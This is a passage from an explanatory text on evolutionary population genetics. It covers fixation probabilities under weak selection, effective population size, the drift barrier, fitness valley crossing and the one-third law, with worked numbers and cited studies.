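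*Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) avoids most of this work when selection is weak. It starts from the neutral case, in which type i takes over with probability equal to its initial share x_i, and solves for a correction proportional to the strength of selection. If each type's fitness is a polynomial in the shares, the correction is a polynomial too. Substituting it into the continuous version of the one-step equations and matching terms gives a small set of linear equations. For three types whose fitness depends linearly on the shares, there are at most nine coefficients to find for each type, whatever the population size.

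If type i has constant fitness 1 + s_i, the result holds for any number of types:

φ_i ≈ x_i + (N x_i/2)(s_i − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of the s values in the initial population. A type beats its neutral chance if its fitness is above that initial average. Take four types with equal shares in a population of 100, and s values of 0.010, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.010. The formula gives fixation probabilities of 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125. Braga and colleagues compared the formula with 100,000 simulated runs per setting for four such types, varying the fitness of one of them, and found close agreement even somewhat beyond the range in which the approximation should formally hold.

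Comparing types in pairs would miss some effects. In a coordination game where each type's fitness is 1 plus s times its share of the population, a type that starts with one third has a one-third chance of fixation against two rivals with a third each. Its chance is lower against a single rival with two thirds, because the larger rival benefits from its own size. In another example, two types raise each other's fitness equally. The partner's help increases a type's chance of fixation if that type starts below half of the population, but reduces it if the type starts above half, where the partner is mainly a competitor.

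The method gives only the first-order effect of selection. For stronger selection in a small population, one can instead solve the full set of one-step equations numerically. Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2015), in *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs*, automate this for two types on small networks, where the number of possible states also grows quickly. One calculation then replaces many simulation runs.

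### Errors in practice

**Overflow.** The products P(k) can exceed the largest number that a computer stores. In the stag hunt with β = 0.5, the largest product is 126 for ten players but about e^720 for 1,600, beyond the usual limit of roughly e^709. A program may then treat the sum as infinite and return ρ = 0. The remedy is to add the logarithms of the γ values, giving L(k) = ln P(k), and to subtract the largest of them, m, before taking exponentials:

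ln ρ_A = −m − ln Σ exp(L(k) − m), with k from 0 to N − 1

Rounding causes a related error. For r = 1.1 and N = 1,000, ρ_B is about 4 × 10⁻⁴³, but a program that computes it as 1 − φ(N − 1) will return zero. Computing ρ_B as ρ_A times the product of all γ, in logarithms if necessary, avoids the subtraction.

Estimating a small ρ by simulation takes many runs. The estimate is the fraction of runs that end in takeover, and its relative standard error is about 1/√(nρ) for n runs. Reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about 100 takeovers, or about 58,000 runs for the lone stag hunter. With only 1,000 runs, there is an 18 per cent chance of seeing no takeovers. That result would mean that ρ is probably below 3/1,000, not that it is zero.

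When ρ shrinks exponentially with N, estimating it by simulation quickly becomes impractical as N grows. *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011) proves that a manageable number of runs is enough if the mutant is at least as fit as the residents, because its chance of fixation is then not too small. For a less fit mutant, the required number may be exponential. Estimating the chance of extinction and subtracting it from 1 doesn't help, because a tiny relative error in a number close to 1 can exceed ρ.

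Limiting the length of runs also biases the estimate. Stag hunters need 99 steps on average to take over and 16 to die out, so discarding unfinished runs removes takeovers more often than extinctions. The algorithms in *Faster Monte-Carlo Algorithms for Fixation Probability of the Moran Process* (2017) instead report that the whole estimate has failed if any run exceeds the limit.

A neutral variant in a population of 100 takes 9,900 Moran steps on average to take over, which is 99 generations of 100 steps each. In the Wright–Fisher model it takes about 200 generations, because drift is half as fast. Kimura's result of 4N_e generations, where N_e is the effective population size, also gives 200. It applies to diploid organisms, which have two gene copies each, so 100 gene copies correspond to an N_e of 50.

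Czuppon and Traulsen note that some versions of the Moran process let the offspring replace its own parent and others do not. Excluding the parent multiplies the probability of every change in the number of mutants by N/(N − 1). The ratios γ, and therefore ρ, stay the same, but a neutral takeover in a population of ten takes 81 steps on average instead of 90.

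## When a worse variant takes over by chance

A variant whose fitness is always 1 per cent below the residents' does worse in every mixture, so the replicator equation predicts that it will disappear. The constant-fitness formula for the Moran process, with r = 0.99, gives a less uniform answer:

| N | ρ | Share of the neutral value | Generations between takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0955 | 96% | 105,000 |
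| 100 | 0.0058 | 58% | 171,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04% | 229 million |

The last column assumes that one birth in 100,000 produces the variant.

### Population size times disadvantage

Write s for the disadvantage, so that r = 1 − s. When s is small, the formula reduces to

Nρ ≈ Ns / (e^(Ns) − 1)

The left side is the fixation probability divided by the neutral benchmark, and the right side contains N and s only as a product. A disadvantage of 0.1 per cent in a population of 1,000 therefore reduces this ratio by the same factor as a disadvantage of 1 per cent in a population of 100. This is because a neutral variant needs about N generations to take over, and a loss of s per generation adds up to about Ns over that time.

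If Ns is far below 1, selection hardly affects which variant takes over. In a population of ten, a variant that is 1 per cent worse takes over with probability 0.0955, and one that is 1 per cent better with probability 0.1045. There is no sharp boundary between neutral variants and those governed by selection. *The Case for Junk DNA* treats a variant as neutral when s is smaller than 1/N, while *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* treats mutations as neutral when Ns is far below 1 and as governed by selection when it is far above 10. Both use the effective population size Ne for N, which is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals.

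The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a single copy of the variant takes over, and larger populations produce more copies. If each birth produces the variant with probability μ, then Nμ copies arise per generation, takeovers occur at a rate of Nμρ, and the average wait is 1/(Nμρ) generations. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) gives the same formula. For a neutral variant, ρ = 1/N and the population size cancels, so with μ = 10⁻⁵ the wait is 100,000 generations at any population size. For the variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage, a population of 1,000 produces ten times as many copies as a population of 100, but each copy is about 13,000 times less likely to take over.

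Moderately harmful mutations do the most damage in the long run. Mild ones take over often but reduce fitness only slightly, and very harmful ones almost never take over. The rate of takeover multiplied by the fitness disadvantage s is greatest at Ns ≈ 1.6, which is a disadvantage of about 1.6 per cent in a population of N = 100.

Harmful mutations that fix by chance can add up to a large loss of fitness. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) deleted a DNA repair gene from a yeast strain to speed up mutation, then started 96 lines from it. They reduced each line to a single cell 80 times over about 1,500 generations, which kept Ne at about 10. Most yeast mutations change fitness by 1 per cent or less, so Ns was around 0.1 or lower and selection could remove few of them. The lines gained 879 mutations on average. Three lines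 died out, and average growth rate fell by 41 per cent.

### Nearly neutral theory

Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most evolutionary changes in DNA and proteins are neutral mutations that drift to fixation. Tomoko Ohta extended this idea to slightly harmful mutations. In her nearly neutral theory, the same mutation can be effectively neutral in a species with a small Ne and subject to selection in a species with a large one. Species with a small Ne should therefore accumulate more harmful changes.

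Bacteria that live inside host cells are a natural test, because their effective populations are small. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* reports that radical amino acid replacements, which swap one amino acid in a protein for a chemically very different one, are more common throughout these bacteria's genomes.

Broader comparisons give less clear results. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (2026) measures the ratio of genetic variation that alters proteins to variation that does not. A high ratio suggests that selection is removing few harmful mutations. Across all the species, the ratio had no significant relationship with Ne. Once the analysis accounted for whether species reproduce sexually, the ratio fell as Ne rose, as the theory predicts, but the model explained only about a quarter of the variation. Other processes can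 also mask the effect. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* reports that one of these in birds is a bias in DNA repair, which spreads some DNA letters at the expense of others, much as selection would.

### The drift barrier

Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. But as copying improves, fewer errors remain to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Under the drift-barrier hypothesis, the mutation rate stops falling when the benefit of the next improvement is too small for selection to overcome drift.

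Lynch estimated that in a sexual species, a variant that raises the mutation rate has a disadvantage about equal to the fitness lost to the extra mutations it causes in one generation. This is because, as *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains, most of the mutations it caused earlier are on other chromosomes and soon separate from it. For a rough calculation, suppose that each genome gains U harmful mutations per generation, that each reduces fitness by 1 per cent, and that the available improvements prevent a tenth of them. An improvement is then worth 0.001U, which exceeds 1/Ne only while U is above 1,000/Ne. The barrier is at U = 0.001 for an Ne of one million and at 0.1 for an Ne of 10,000.

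Mutation rates vary in the predicted direction. The rate per DNA letter is roughly proportional to 1/Ne across a thousandfold range of Ne, according to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) finds a similar inverse relationship for small insertions and deletions in 14 species of bacteria and eukaryotes.

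The main objection concerns the level of the rates. Liu and Zhang estimated the barrier for nine species and compared it with the observed number of single-letter mutations per generation in the functional part of the genome. Four of them are:

| Species | Ne | Estimated barrier | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Baker's yeast | 1 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
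| Fruit fly | 1 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.19 |
| Human | 1 × 10⁴ | 0.15 | 2.9 |

The observed mutation rates rise as Ne falls, but they are about 20 times the barrier in humans and over 3,000 times in yeast. These estimates depend on assumed parameters, though an error of that size would be surprising. The yeast lines provide separate evidence. After Liu and Zhang put the repair gene back, 13 of the 44 lines they could compare had a significantly lower mutation rate than their ancestor, and 19 had a higher one. If selection had pushed the rate down to the barrier, random mutations should rarely lower it, and should not lower it by the 40 per cent or more seen in those 13 lines. Liu and Zhang conclude that selection holds the yeast rate at an intermediate level, because accurate copying takes time and energy and because some mutations are beneficial.

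The drift barrier also has difficulty explaining mutation rates in animals. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of these rates fall between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per DNA letter per generation, despite great differences in lifespan and development. One proposed explanation keeps the barrier but assumes that variants add mutations every year instead of every generation. Such a variant does more harm in long-lived species, which also tend to have a small Ne, so stronger selection against it offsets the stronger drift. The drift barrier therefore fits the broad pattern across distantly related organisms better than it fits the differences among animals or the actual rate in yeast.

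### Muller's ratchet

The fixation formula treats one variant at a time, and it shows that a variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage is very unlikely to take over a population of 1,000. The population's fitness can still decline if harmful mutations keep arising all over the genome and offspring inherit the genome as a unit.

Suppose each newborn gains U new harmful mutations on average, each of which multiplies fitness by 1 − s. In a very large asexual population, mutation and selection balance when the number of harmful mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean U/s. The share of individuals with none is then e^(−U/s), a result that John Haigh published in 1978. With U = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the average individual has five harmful mutations and 0.7 per cent have none, or about seven individuals in a population of 1,000.

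Seven individuals can easily leave no mutation-free descendants. Once that happens, the best remaining individuals have one harmful mutation, and their offspring can't be mutation-free unless a new mutation reverses the old one. The group with one mutation is now the fittest, and it soon shrinks to about the size of the old one, so it disappears in the same way. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Losing the fittest group takes a long time if that group is large. With the same U and s, a population of 100,000 would have about 670 mutation-free individuals.

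Sexual reproduction can reverse a turn of the ratchet, because two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither. In the 2026 comparison of eukaryotes, asexual species had a higher share of protein-altering variation than sexual ones. This is consistent with the ratchet, but also with any other process that makes selection less effective when whole genomes are inherited together.

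### Crossing a fitness valley

A harmful mutation can also be the first step towards an improvement. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by s, but adding a second gives an advantage of g over the original type. Biologists call the low point between the original type and the double mutant a fitness valley. The population can cross it in two ways. In sequential fixation, the first mutation takes over by drift and the second arises later. In stochastic tunnelling, which Iwasa, Michor and Nowak analysed in 2004, the second mutation arises while the first is still rare, so the harmful type never takes over.

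Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) explain in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* when tunnelling works. If the first mutation is neutral, its line of descendants survives for T generations with probability about 1/T and, if it does, has about T members by then. Such a line contains roughly T² individual lifetimes. In each lifetime, the second mutation occurs with probability μ and then escapes early extinction with probability about g. The line is therefore likely to succeed once T reaches about 1/√(μg), and its chance of lasting that long is about √(μg).

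A disadvantage larger than √(μg) prevents the line from growing much beyond 1/s members, and the chance of success falls to about μg/s. Tunnelling is the main route when this chance exceeds the fixation probability of the first mutation. The population size at which the two are equal is

N ≈ 1/√(μg) if s is far below √(μg)

N ≈ (1/s) ln(1 + s²/(μg)) if s is far above it

With s = 0.01, g = 0.1 and μ = 10⁻⁵ for both mutations, each first mutation has about a 10⁻⁴ chance of tunnelling, which exceeds its chance of fixation in populations above about 460. In a population of 100, the first mutation takes over with probability 0.0058, so sequential fixation is the usual route, and crossing takes about 180,000 generations. In a population of 1,000, fixation of the first mutation is over 200 times less likely than tunnelling, and crossing takes about a million generations. In a population of 10,000,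 tunnelling takes only about 100,000 generations because more first mutations arise. Crossing is slowest in medium-sized populations because they are too large for drift to fix the first mutation and too small to produce many chances to tunnel.

A similar pattern appears when an immediately beneficial mutation is also available. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, find that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to acquire it, even when it leads to an evolutionary dead end.

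Weissman and colleagues show that requiring a second neutral mutation before the beneficial one multiplies the chance of success by (μ/g)^(1/4), or one tenth here, provided the population is much larger than 10,000. A naive estimate would multiply it by μ, or 10⁻⁵. The chance falls less than that because the rare lines that drift to a large size produce many mutants, and some of those mutants' lines also drift to a large size.

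Gokhale and colleagues find that if d mutations can occur in any order, the wait for the first step is d times shorter than if only one order works. For example, a cell gains an advantage from losing a tumour suppressor gene only after it loses both copies, and either can go first. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher find in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination, which mixes genes between individuals, can shorten the crossing by orders of magnitude. But frequent recombination breaks up the beneficial pair, and if the single mutants are harmful enough, the wait grows exponentially with population size.

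### When the population size can vary

All these calculations keep N fixed. If the population grows while a harmful variant is present, drift weakens. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016) find in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* that faster growth makes a consistently worse mutant less likely to take over. The outcome can be quite different if the variants affect how many individuals the environment can support.

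*Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a model where some microbes produce a substance that helps all microbes nearby reproduce. A population of only producers averages N₁ individuals, more than the N₂ in a population of only non-producers. Production lowers the producers' birth rate by a fraction s, so in an infinite population non-producers always take over.

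Suppose first that production costs nothing. Each type's chance of takeover then equals its initial share of the population. A lone producer among N₂ non-producers succeeds with probability 1/N₂, and a lone non-producer among N₁ producers with the smaller probability 1/N₁. If the numbers are 150 and 100, producers are one and a half times as likely to replace non-producers as the reverse. With a cost, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive for producers to keep this lead can be written as

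N₂s < ln(N₁/N₂)

The result again depends on the product of population size and disadvantage. Producers can tolerate a disadvantage of up to 0.4 per cent with 150 and 100 individuals, but only 0.04 per cent with 1,500 and 1,000.

"Reversal" here means that a lone producer is more likely to take over than a lone non-producer. If production lowers fitness, selection still opposes the producer by the neutral benchmark, because its chance of taking over is below 1/N₂. The producer has the better chance of the two because it faces a smaller resident population. This advantage requires the residents to have settled at their usual size before it arrives. If the population starts with equal numbers of both types, the non-producers are more likely to take over.

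This condition requires populations that are unrealistically small for most microbes. Dividing a large population into small patches with little migration between them removes this obstacle, because the condition then applies to the numbers within each patch. It also doubles the reproductive disadvantage that producers can overcome, because their patches hold more individuals and so send out more migrants. The effect weakens and eventually disappears if individuals or the shared substance move too freely. In an experiment cited by Constable and colleagues, yeast that did not make a sugar-digesting enzyme started as 1 per cent of a population on an agar plate and became undetectable after about 800 generations. This agrees with the model, but the result could also have arisen because producers on a plate often have relatives as neighbours, which helps them too.

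Random variation in offspring number can produce a reversal even by the neutral benchmark. If a type has 10 of 20 individuals, gaining five raises its share by 10 percentage points, to 15 of 25, while losing five lowers it by 17, to 5 of 15. So when two types have the same average growth, the one whose numbers vary more tends to lose share. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a game in which cooperators give up some of their own payoff to help others and defectors do not. Defectors always get higher payoffs and have more offspring on average, but higher payoffs also make the number of offspring more variable.

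Under weak selection, cooperators take over more often than their initial share implies if each unit of payoff increases the variance in offspring number more than M times as much as it increases the mean, where M is the number of individuals the environment can support. For M = 100, the ratio of these two increases must exceed 100. When offspring arrive one at a time at random, the ratio is only 1, so cooperators do not gain this advantage. In the examples that Wang and colleagues simulated, the ratio was large enough when individuals with higher payoffs reproduced less often but had larger litters.

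## Estimating the effective population size

The formulas so far use the headcount as N. In most real populations, a few individuals leave many copies or numbers crash from time to time, which makes drift stronger than expected from the headcount. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population, usually a Wright–Fisher population of constant size, that would show as much drift as the real one. Using Ne is so common that, according to *Coalescent processes emerging from large deviations* (2023), N in a model usually stands for the overall strength of drift and not for a literal number of cells.

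### Two measures of drift

*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* defines the effective population size (Ne) as the size of an ideal population with the same drift and inbreeding as the real one. Drift and inbreeding give two separate ways to calculate it.

In an ideal population of N, a neutral variant with share x has a share x′ in the next generation, with variance x(1 − x)/N. Solving for N gives the variance effective size:

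Ne = x(1 − x) / Var(x′)

The other calculation uses diversity, H, the chance that two different individuals carry different variants. In the ideal population two individuals have the same parent with probability 1/N, and they then carry the same variant. H therefore falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average, and the effective size based on diversity is

Ne = H / (H − H′)

where H′ is the expected diversity one generation later.

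The variance effective size and the effective size based on diversity can differ when the population grows or shrinks. If ten parents have 1,000 offspring, the variance effective size is 1,000, because 1,000 random draws keep each type's share close to its share among the parents. The effective size based on diversity is 10, because two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent with probability 1/10. If 1,000 parents have ten offspring, the variance effective size is 10 and the one based on diversity is 1,000. The difference averages out over many generations of growth and decline, because each generation's size counts once in both calculations.

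### Unequal numbers of offspring

In the 1970s Cannings proposed a general model in which offspring numbers can follow any distribution, provided that the population size stays constant and everyone has the same prospects beforehand. Let σ² be the variance in the number of offspring per individual, whose mean is 1. For this model Der (2010), in *A Theory of Generalised Population Processes*, gives the variance of x′ as σ²x(1 − x)/(N − 1), and diversity falls by a fraction σ²/(N − 1) per generation. Both measures then give

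Ne = (N − 1)/σ²

Under Wright–Fisher, σ² is 1 − 1/N and Ne equals N. Suppose instead that, in each round, two of ten hunters are picked at random, five hunters copy each of the two, and nobody copies the other eight. The variance in the number of copiers per hunter is then σ² = (2 × 4² + 8 × 1²)/10 = 4, so Ne = (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25. Trait frequencies among the ten hunters drift as fast as in an ideal population of about two. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies the concept to copying of this kind.

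Over N steps of the Moran process, σ² is about 2, so Ne is about N/2, which matches the process having twice as much drift per generation as the Wright-Fisher model. Ne can also exceed the actual population size. For example, if every individual leaves exactly one copy, σ² is zero and the frequencies of the types never change.

### Changing population size

When the size varies, the fractions of diversity that survive each generation multiply. After t generations with sizes N₁ to N_t, the surviving fraction is (1 − 1/N₁)(1 − 1/N₂)…(1 − 1/N_t). Setting this equal to (1 − 1/Ne)^t gives, if no generation is very small,

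1/Ne ≈ (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_t)/t

Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the population sizes in each generation, which small values dominate. For nine generations of 1,000 and one of 10, the mean of 1/N is (0.009 + 0.1)/10 = 0.0109, so Ne is about 92, although the average size is 901. Multiplying the exact fractions of diversity kept in each generation gives 88. The population loses 10.8 per cent of its diversity over the ten generations, nearly all of it in the generation of 10.

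### Buri's fruit flies

Peter Buri measured drift directly in an experiment published in 1956. According to a textbook figure from Macmillan, each population had eight male and eight female fruit flies and started with two versions of an eye-colour gene, bw and bw75, at equal frequency. Each of the three combinations of these versions gives a different eye colour, so Buri could count the gene copies by looking at the flies. He took 16 flies from each generation's offspring as the next parents, for 19 generations.

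Buri ran two series, one of 107 populations and one of 105. By the end of the larger series, bw75 had been lost from 30 populations and become fixed in 28, close to the even split that neutral drift predicts. But populations became uniform too quickly for an Ne of 16, which would leave only about a fifth of them uniform after 19 generations. An Ne of 9 predicts about half, near the 58 out of 107 that Buri found. In the series of 105, diversity fell roughly as it would in an ideal population of 11.5 flies.

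A likely reason is that some flies mated more successfully or left more surviving offspring than others. For diploid organisms with a mean of two offspring per individual, the formula becomes Ne = (4N − 2)/(V + 2), where V is the variance in offspring number. An Ne of 11.5 requires V to be about 3.4, while Wright–Fisher sampling gives 1.9.

These values are 56 and 72 per cent of the headcount. *Estimation of the effective size in D. experimental populations* (Nozawa, 1970) gives a range of 56 to 83 per cent for several fly experiments, including Buri's. Nozawa's own earlier experiment gave 35 to 62 per cent in populations of fewer than ten flies and only 22 to 30 per cent in larger ones. Nozawa thought these values too small and repeated the work. There is no standard conversion from headcount to Ne, even for one species in a laboratory.

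The same approach can estimate Ne in other populations. Neutral variants that start with share x₀ have an expected variance of x₀(1 − x₀)[1 − (1 − 1/Ne)^t] after t generations. Dividing the observed variance by x₀(1 − x₀) gives a number F, and

Ne ≈ −t / ln(1 − F)

If F is 0.05 after 20 generations, Ne is about 390. An analyst who counts only a sample must first subtract the variance due to sampling. Selection is harder to correct for because it also changes frequencies and can make drift look stronger than it is. The variants' starting frequencies matter less. *Estimating the Effective Population Size from Temporal Allele Frequency Changes* tested one such estimator in simulations where most variants started out very rare or very common. The estimates were very slightly too high and somewhat more variable, but the difference faded over more generations.

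### Why fixation depends on both Ne and the headcount

Ne sets both the speed of drift and, through the product sNe, the power of selection. But a single copy is a share 1/N of the actual population, not 1/Ne. Kimura's formula therefore needs both numbers:

ρ ≈ (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe))

As s approaches zero, this formula gives the neutral benchmark 1/N, whatever Ne is. For a beneficial variant with a large sNe, it reduces to 2sNe/N, or about 2s/σ². Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2020), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove this result for a class of Cannings models, in the limit of large populations with s small but well above 1/√N. If the advantage is slight, only the variance of the offspring distribution matters, as Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele* explains. This holds only if the variance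 is moderate and very large families are rare enough.

For a single copy among 1,000 individuals, the formula gives:

| Variant | σ² ≈ 1, Ne = 1,000 | σ² ≈ 5, Ne = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 0.0198 | 0.0041 |
| Neutral | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1% worse | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A common mistake is to replace N with Ne everywhere. With Ne = 200, this would give fixation probabilities of 0.020 for the better variant and 0.005 for the neutral one, both about five times too high.

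The headcount N cancels from the long-run rate of takeovers, Nμρ, which is approximately 2μsNe/(1 − e^(−2sNe)), where μ is the chance that a birth produces the variant. At the same Ne, a larger headcount produces more new copies of the variant, but each is less likely to take over. Measures of diversity often need both N and Ne too, so *Allele Frequency Spectra as a General Tool for Modeling Genetic Diversity* keeps them separate.

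### When no single Ne is enough

The harmonic mean of population size over generations is the same whether a variant arises before a crash or during it, but the variant's prospects differ. If a variant has one copy when the population falls from 1,000 to ten random survivors, it has a 1 per cent chance of being among them, however useful it would have been later. A variant that first appears among the ten starts at a frequency of 10 per cent.

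Very large families cause a deeper problem. *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed* (Eldon and Wakeley, 2006) presents a model in which one individual can have enough offspring to replace a sizeable share of the population. *Exchangeable coalescents beyond the Cannings class* (2022) describes a general version, in which copies of a random individual replace a random fraction of the population each generation, and that fraction varies between generations. Eldon and Wakeley found five possible descriptions of genetic diversity in a large population, depending on how mutation and reproduction scale. Only one is the usual model, and the others make very different predictions.

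Der, Epstein and Plotkin (2011), in *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift*, studied models that have the same mean and variance as Wright–Fisher but may otherwise differ. In an extreme case from Der's dissertation, every individual has exactly one offspring per generation until, after N generations on average, one random individual replaces the entire population. The offspring variance is 1 − 1/N, as under Wright–Fisher, so both measures give Ne = N. Yet with N = 1,000, a lone neutral variant lasts 1,000 generations on average before it is fixed or lost, compared with about 15 under Wright–Fisher.

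Selection is also more effective. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage, starting from one copy in 1,000, has a fixation probability of 0.51 by Der's formula, against 0.0198 under Wright–Fisher. Between replacements the variant grows steadily, and its chance of winning the next replacement equals its share of the population at that moment. It needs about 690 generations to reach half of the population, and half of the intervals between replacements are longer than that. The formula treats growth as smooth, but if the extra births occur at random, the probability is still about 0.48.

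Harmful variants are also more likely to take over than under the Wright–Fisher model. A lone variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage does so with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵, about two million times the Wright–Fisher value. It needs only one lucky replacement soon after it appears, whereas in a Wright–Fisher population it would have to spread by drift against selection for many generations.

These results depend on how often replacements happen. If one happens every 100 generations on average, Ne is 100 and the better variant's fixation probability is 0.0069, while Kimura's formula gives 0.0023 for the same Ne and N. If one happens every ten generations, both calculations give 0.0011, barely above the neutral benchmark, because chance decides the outcome before selection has time to have much effect.

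The comparison also depends on what stays fixed. Among models with the same offspring variance, Der finds that Wright–Fisher is close to the worst case for a new beneficial variant. Its chance there is about 2s, and no model in the class can push it much below s. But Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2024), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele*, find that skewed reproduction lowers the chance. They let the probability of having k offspring fall as k^(−1−α), with α between 1 and 2, so that the variance has no finite limit in large populations. They prove that if s is small but well above N^(1−α), then

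ρ ≈ (αs)^(1/(α−1))

With s = 0.01 and α = 1.5, this is 0.000225, far below the 0.02 that the formula approaches as α nears 2.

The two findings are compatible, because Birkner and colleagues hold the number of individuals fixed and let Ne fall. In their model with α = 1.5 and a million individuals, the rate at which pairs of lineages merge implies an Ne of only about 2,260. Kimura's formula with that Ne gives a beneficial variant a fixation probability of 0.000045, a fifth of the actual value. Skewed reproduction therefore reduces the variant's chance of fixation, but by less than one would expect from the fall in Ne.

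An analyst therefore has to know how common very large families are. In one set of models, Der shows that the standard theory still holds in large populations if the probability of a change by k carriers falls at least as fast as 1/k³. Birkner and colleagues cite genetic evidence of more skewed reproduction in Atlantic cod, Japanese sardine, influenza and the tuberculosis bacterium. Estimates of Ne usually match only the variance, which cannot rule out such skew. Der reports that models with frequent large jumps were plausible for several evolutionary data sets once the whole distribution of changes was compared. If such a model is correct, an analyst who assumes Wright–Fisher will overestimate a successful variant's advantage.

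## Testing whether selection favours a strategy

In the stag hunt among ten players with β = 0.5, a lone hare hunter is less likely to take over than a neutral variant, but 33 times as likely to take over as a lone stag hunter. Selection therefore favours hare when the comparison is with stag, but not when it is with a neutral variant.

Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, set out the two questions separately:

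- Benchmark test: is ρ_A above 1/N? If so, selection makes it more likely that A replaces B than drift alone would.
- Head-to-head test: is ρ_A above ρ_B? If so, a lone A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than the reverse.

A strategy can pass one test and fail the other, because ρ_A and ρ_B can both lie below 1/N or both lie above it. The benchmark test suits questions about one new variant in an established population, while the head-to-head test matters more when rare mutations keep producing both strategies.

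### The one-third law

The exact formula for ρ settles the benchmark test for any particular game, but the inequality ρ_A > 1/N has no simple general solution. Weak selection makes it manageable. To first order in β, and with the constant s equal to 1,

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × Σ (N − i) D_i

where the payoff difference with i A players is

D_i = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i) − ci − d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

Each of the four payoffs contributes its own sum, with i running from 1 to N − 1:

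- for a: Σ (N − i)(i − 1) = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6
- for b: Σ (N − i)² = N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/6
- for c: Σ (N − i)i = N(N − 1)(N + 1)/6
- for d: Σ (N − i)(N − i − 1) = N(N − 1)(2N − 4)/6

Taking out the common factor gives

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (β/6N) × [a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) − c(N + 1) − d(2N − 4)]

So under weak selection, A passes the benchmark test if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

Nowak and colleagues derived this condition for the Moran process. In a population of two it reduces to b > c, because an A player can only meet a B player. In a large population it becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, which means that A earns more than B when A's share is one third. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, this holds exactly when A's invasion barrier x* is below 1/3, a result known as the one-third law. Selection then favours a lone A mutant even though it earns less than the residents when it first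 appears.

### Why the fraction is one third

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain the figure of one third by counting the opponents that players meet before the mutant type is lost or fixed. Under weak selection, the number of A players changes almost as it would for a neutral variant. In the Moran process, a population that starts with one neutral mutant spends N/j steps on average with j mutants. Most of these steps leave the number of mutants unchanged, for example because one resident replaces another. The average number of steps that change it is only 2(N − j)/N.

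In a population of ten, that is 1.8 steps with one mutant, 1.6 with two, and so on down to 0.2 with nine. These numbers fall in a straight line, forming a triangle that is tallest at zero mutants. The triangle's centre of gravity is one third of the way along its base from the tall end, so in a large population the average share of mutants during these steps is one third.

The condition for finite N also follows from the exact encounter counts. Over all steps that change the population, an A player meets A and B players in the ratio N − 2 to 2N − 1, and a B player meets them in the ratio N + 1 to 2N − 4. These four numbers are the coefficients of a, b, c and d in the condition, so it compares the average payoffs of the two strategies along the mutant's path.

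*Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) proves the law from family trees instead. The proof takes an A player and a B player who compete for a place, plus a third individual whom they might play against, and traces all three back to the time when the mutant appeared. In a large neutral population, the third individual is equally likely to share an ancestor since then with the A player, with the B player or with neither. It carries A only if it shares one with the A player, so the probability that it carries A is again one third.

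Ohtsuki and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the one-third law. Estimating a fixation probability close to 1/N takes at least on the order of N repeated experiments. Measuring whether A does better than B when A makes up one third of the population takes far fewer, provided the population is large and selection is weak.

### Risk dominance

For the head-to-head test, the Fermi rule gives ρ_B/ρ_A = exp(−βΣD_i). Every mixed state now counts equally, whereas the benchmark test gives more weight to states with few A players. Adding up the payoff differences shows that ρ_A > ρ_B if

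a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

This holds at any β for the Fermi rule and for the Moran process with exponential fitness, and under weak selection for the other standard rules. In a large population the condition becomes a + b > c + d, so A must be risk-dominant. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, the barrier x* must also be below one half.

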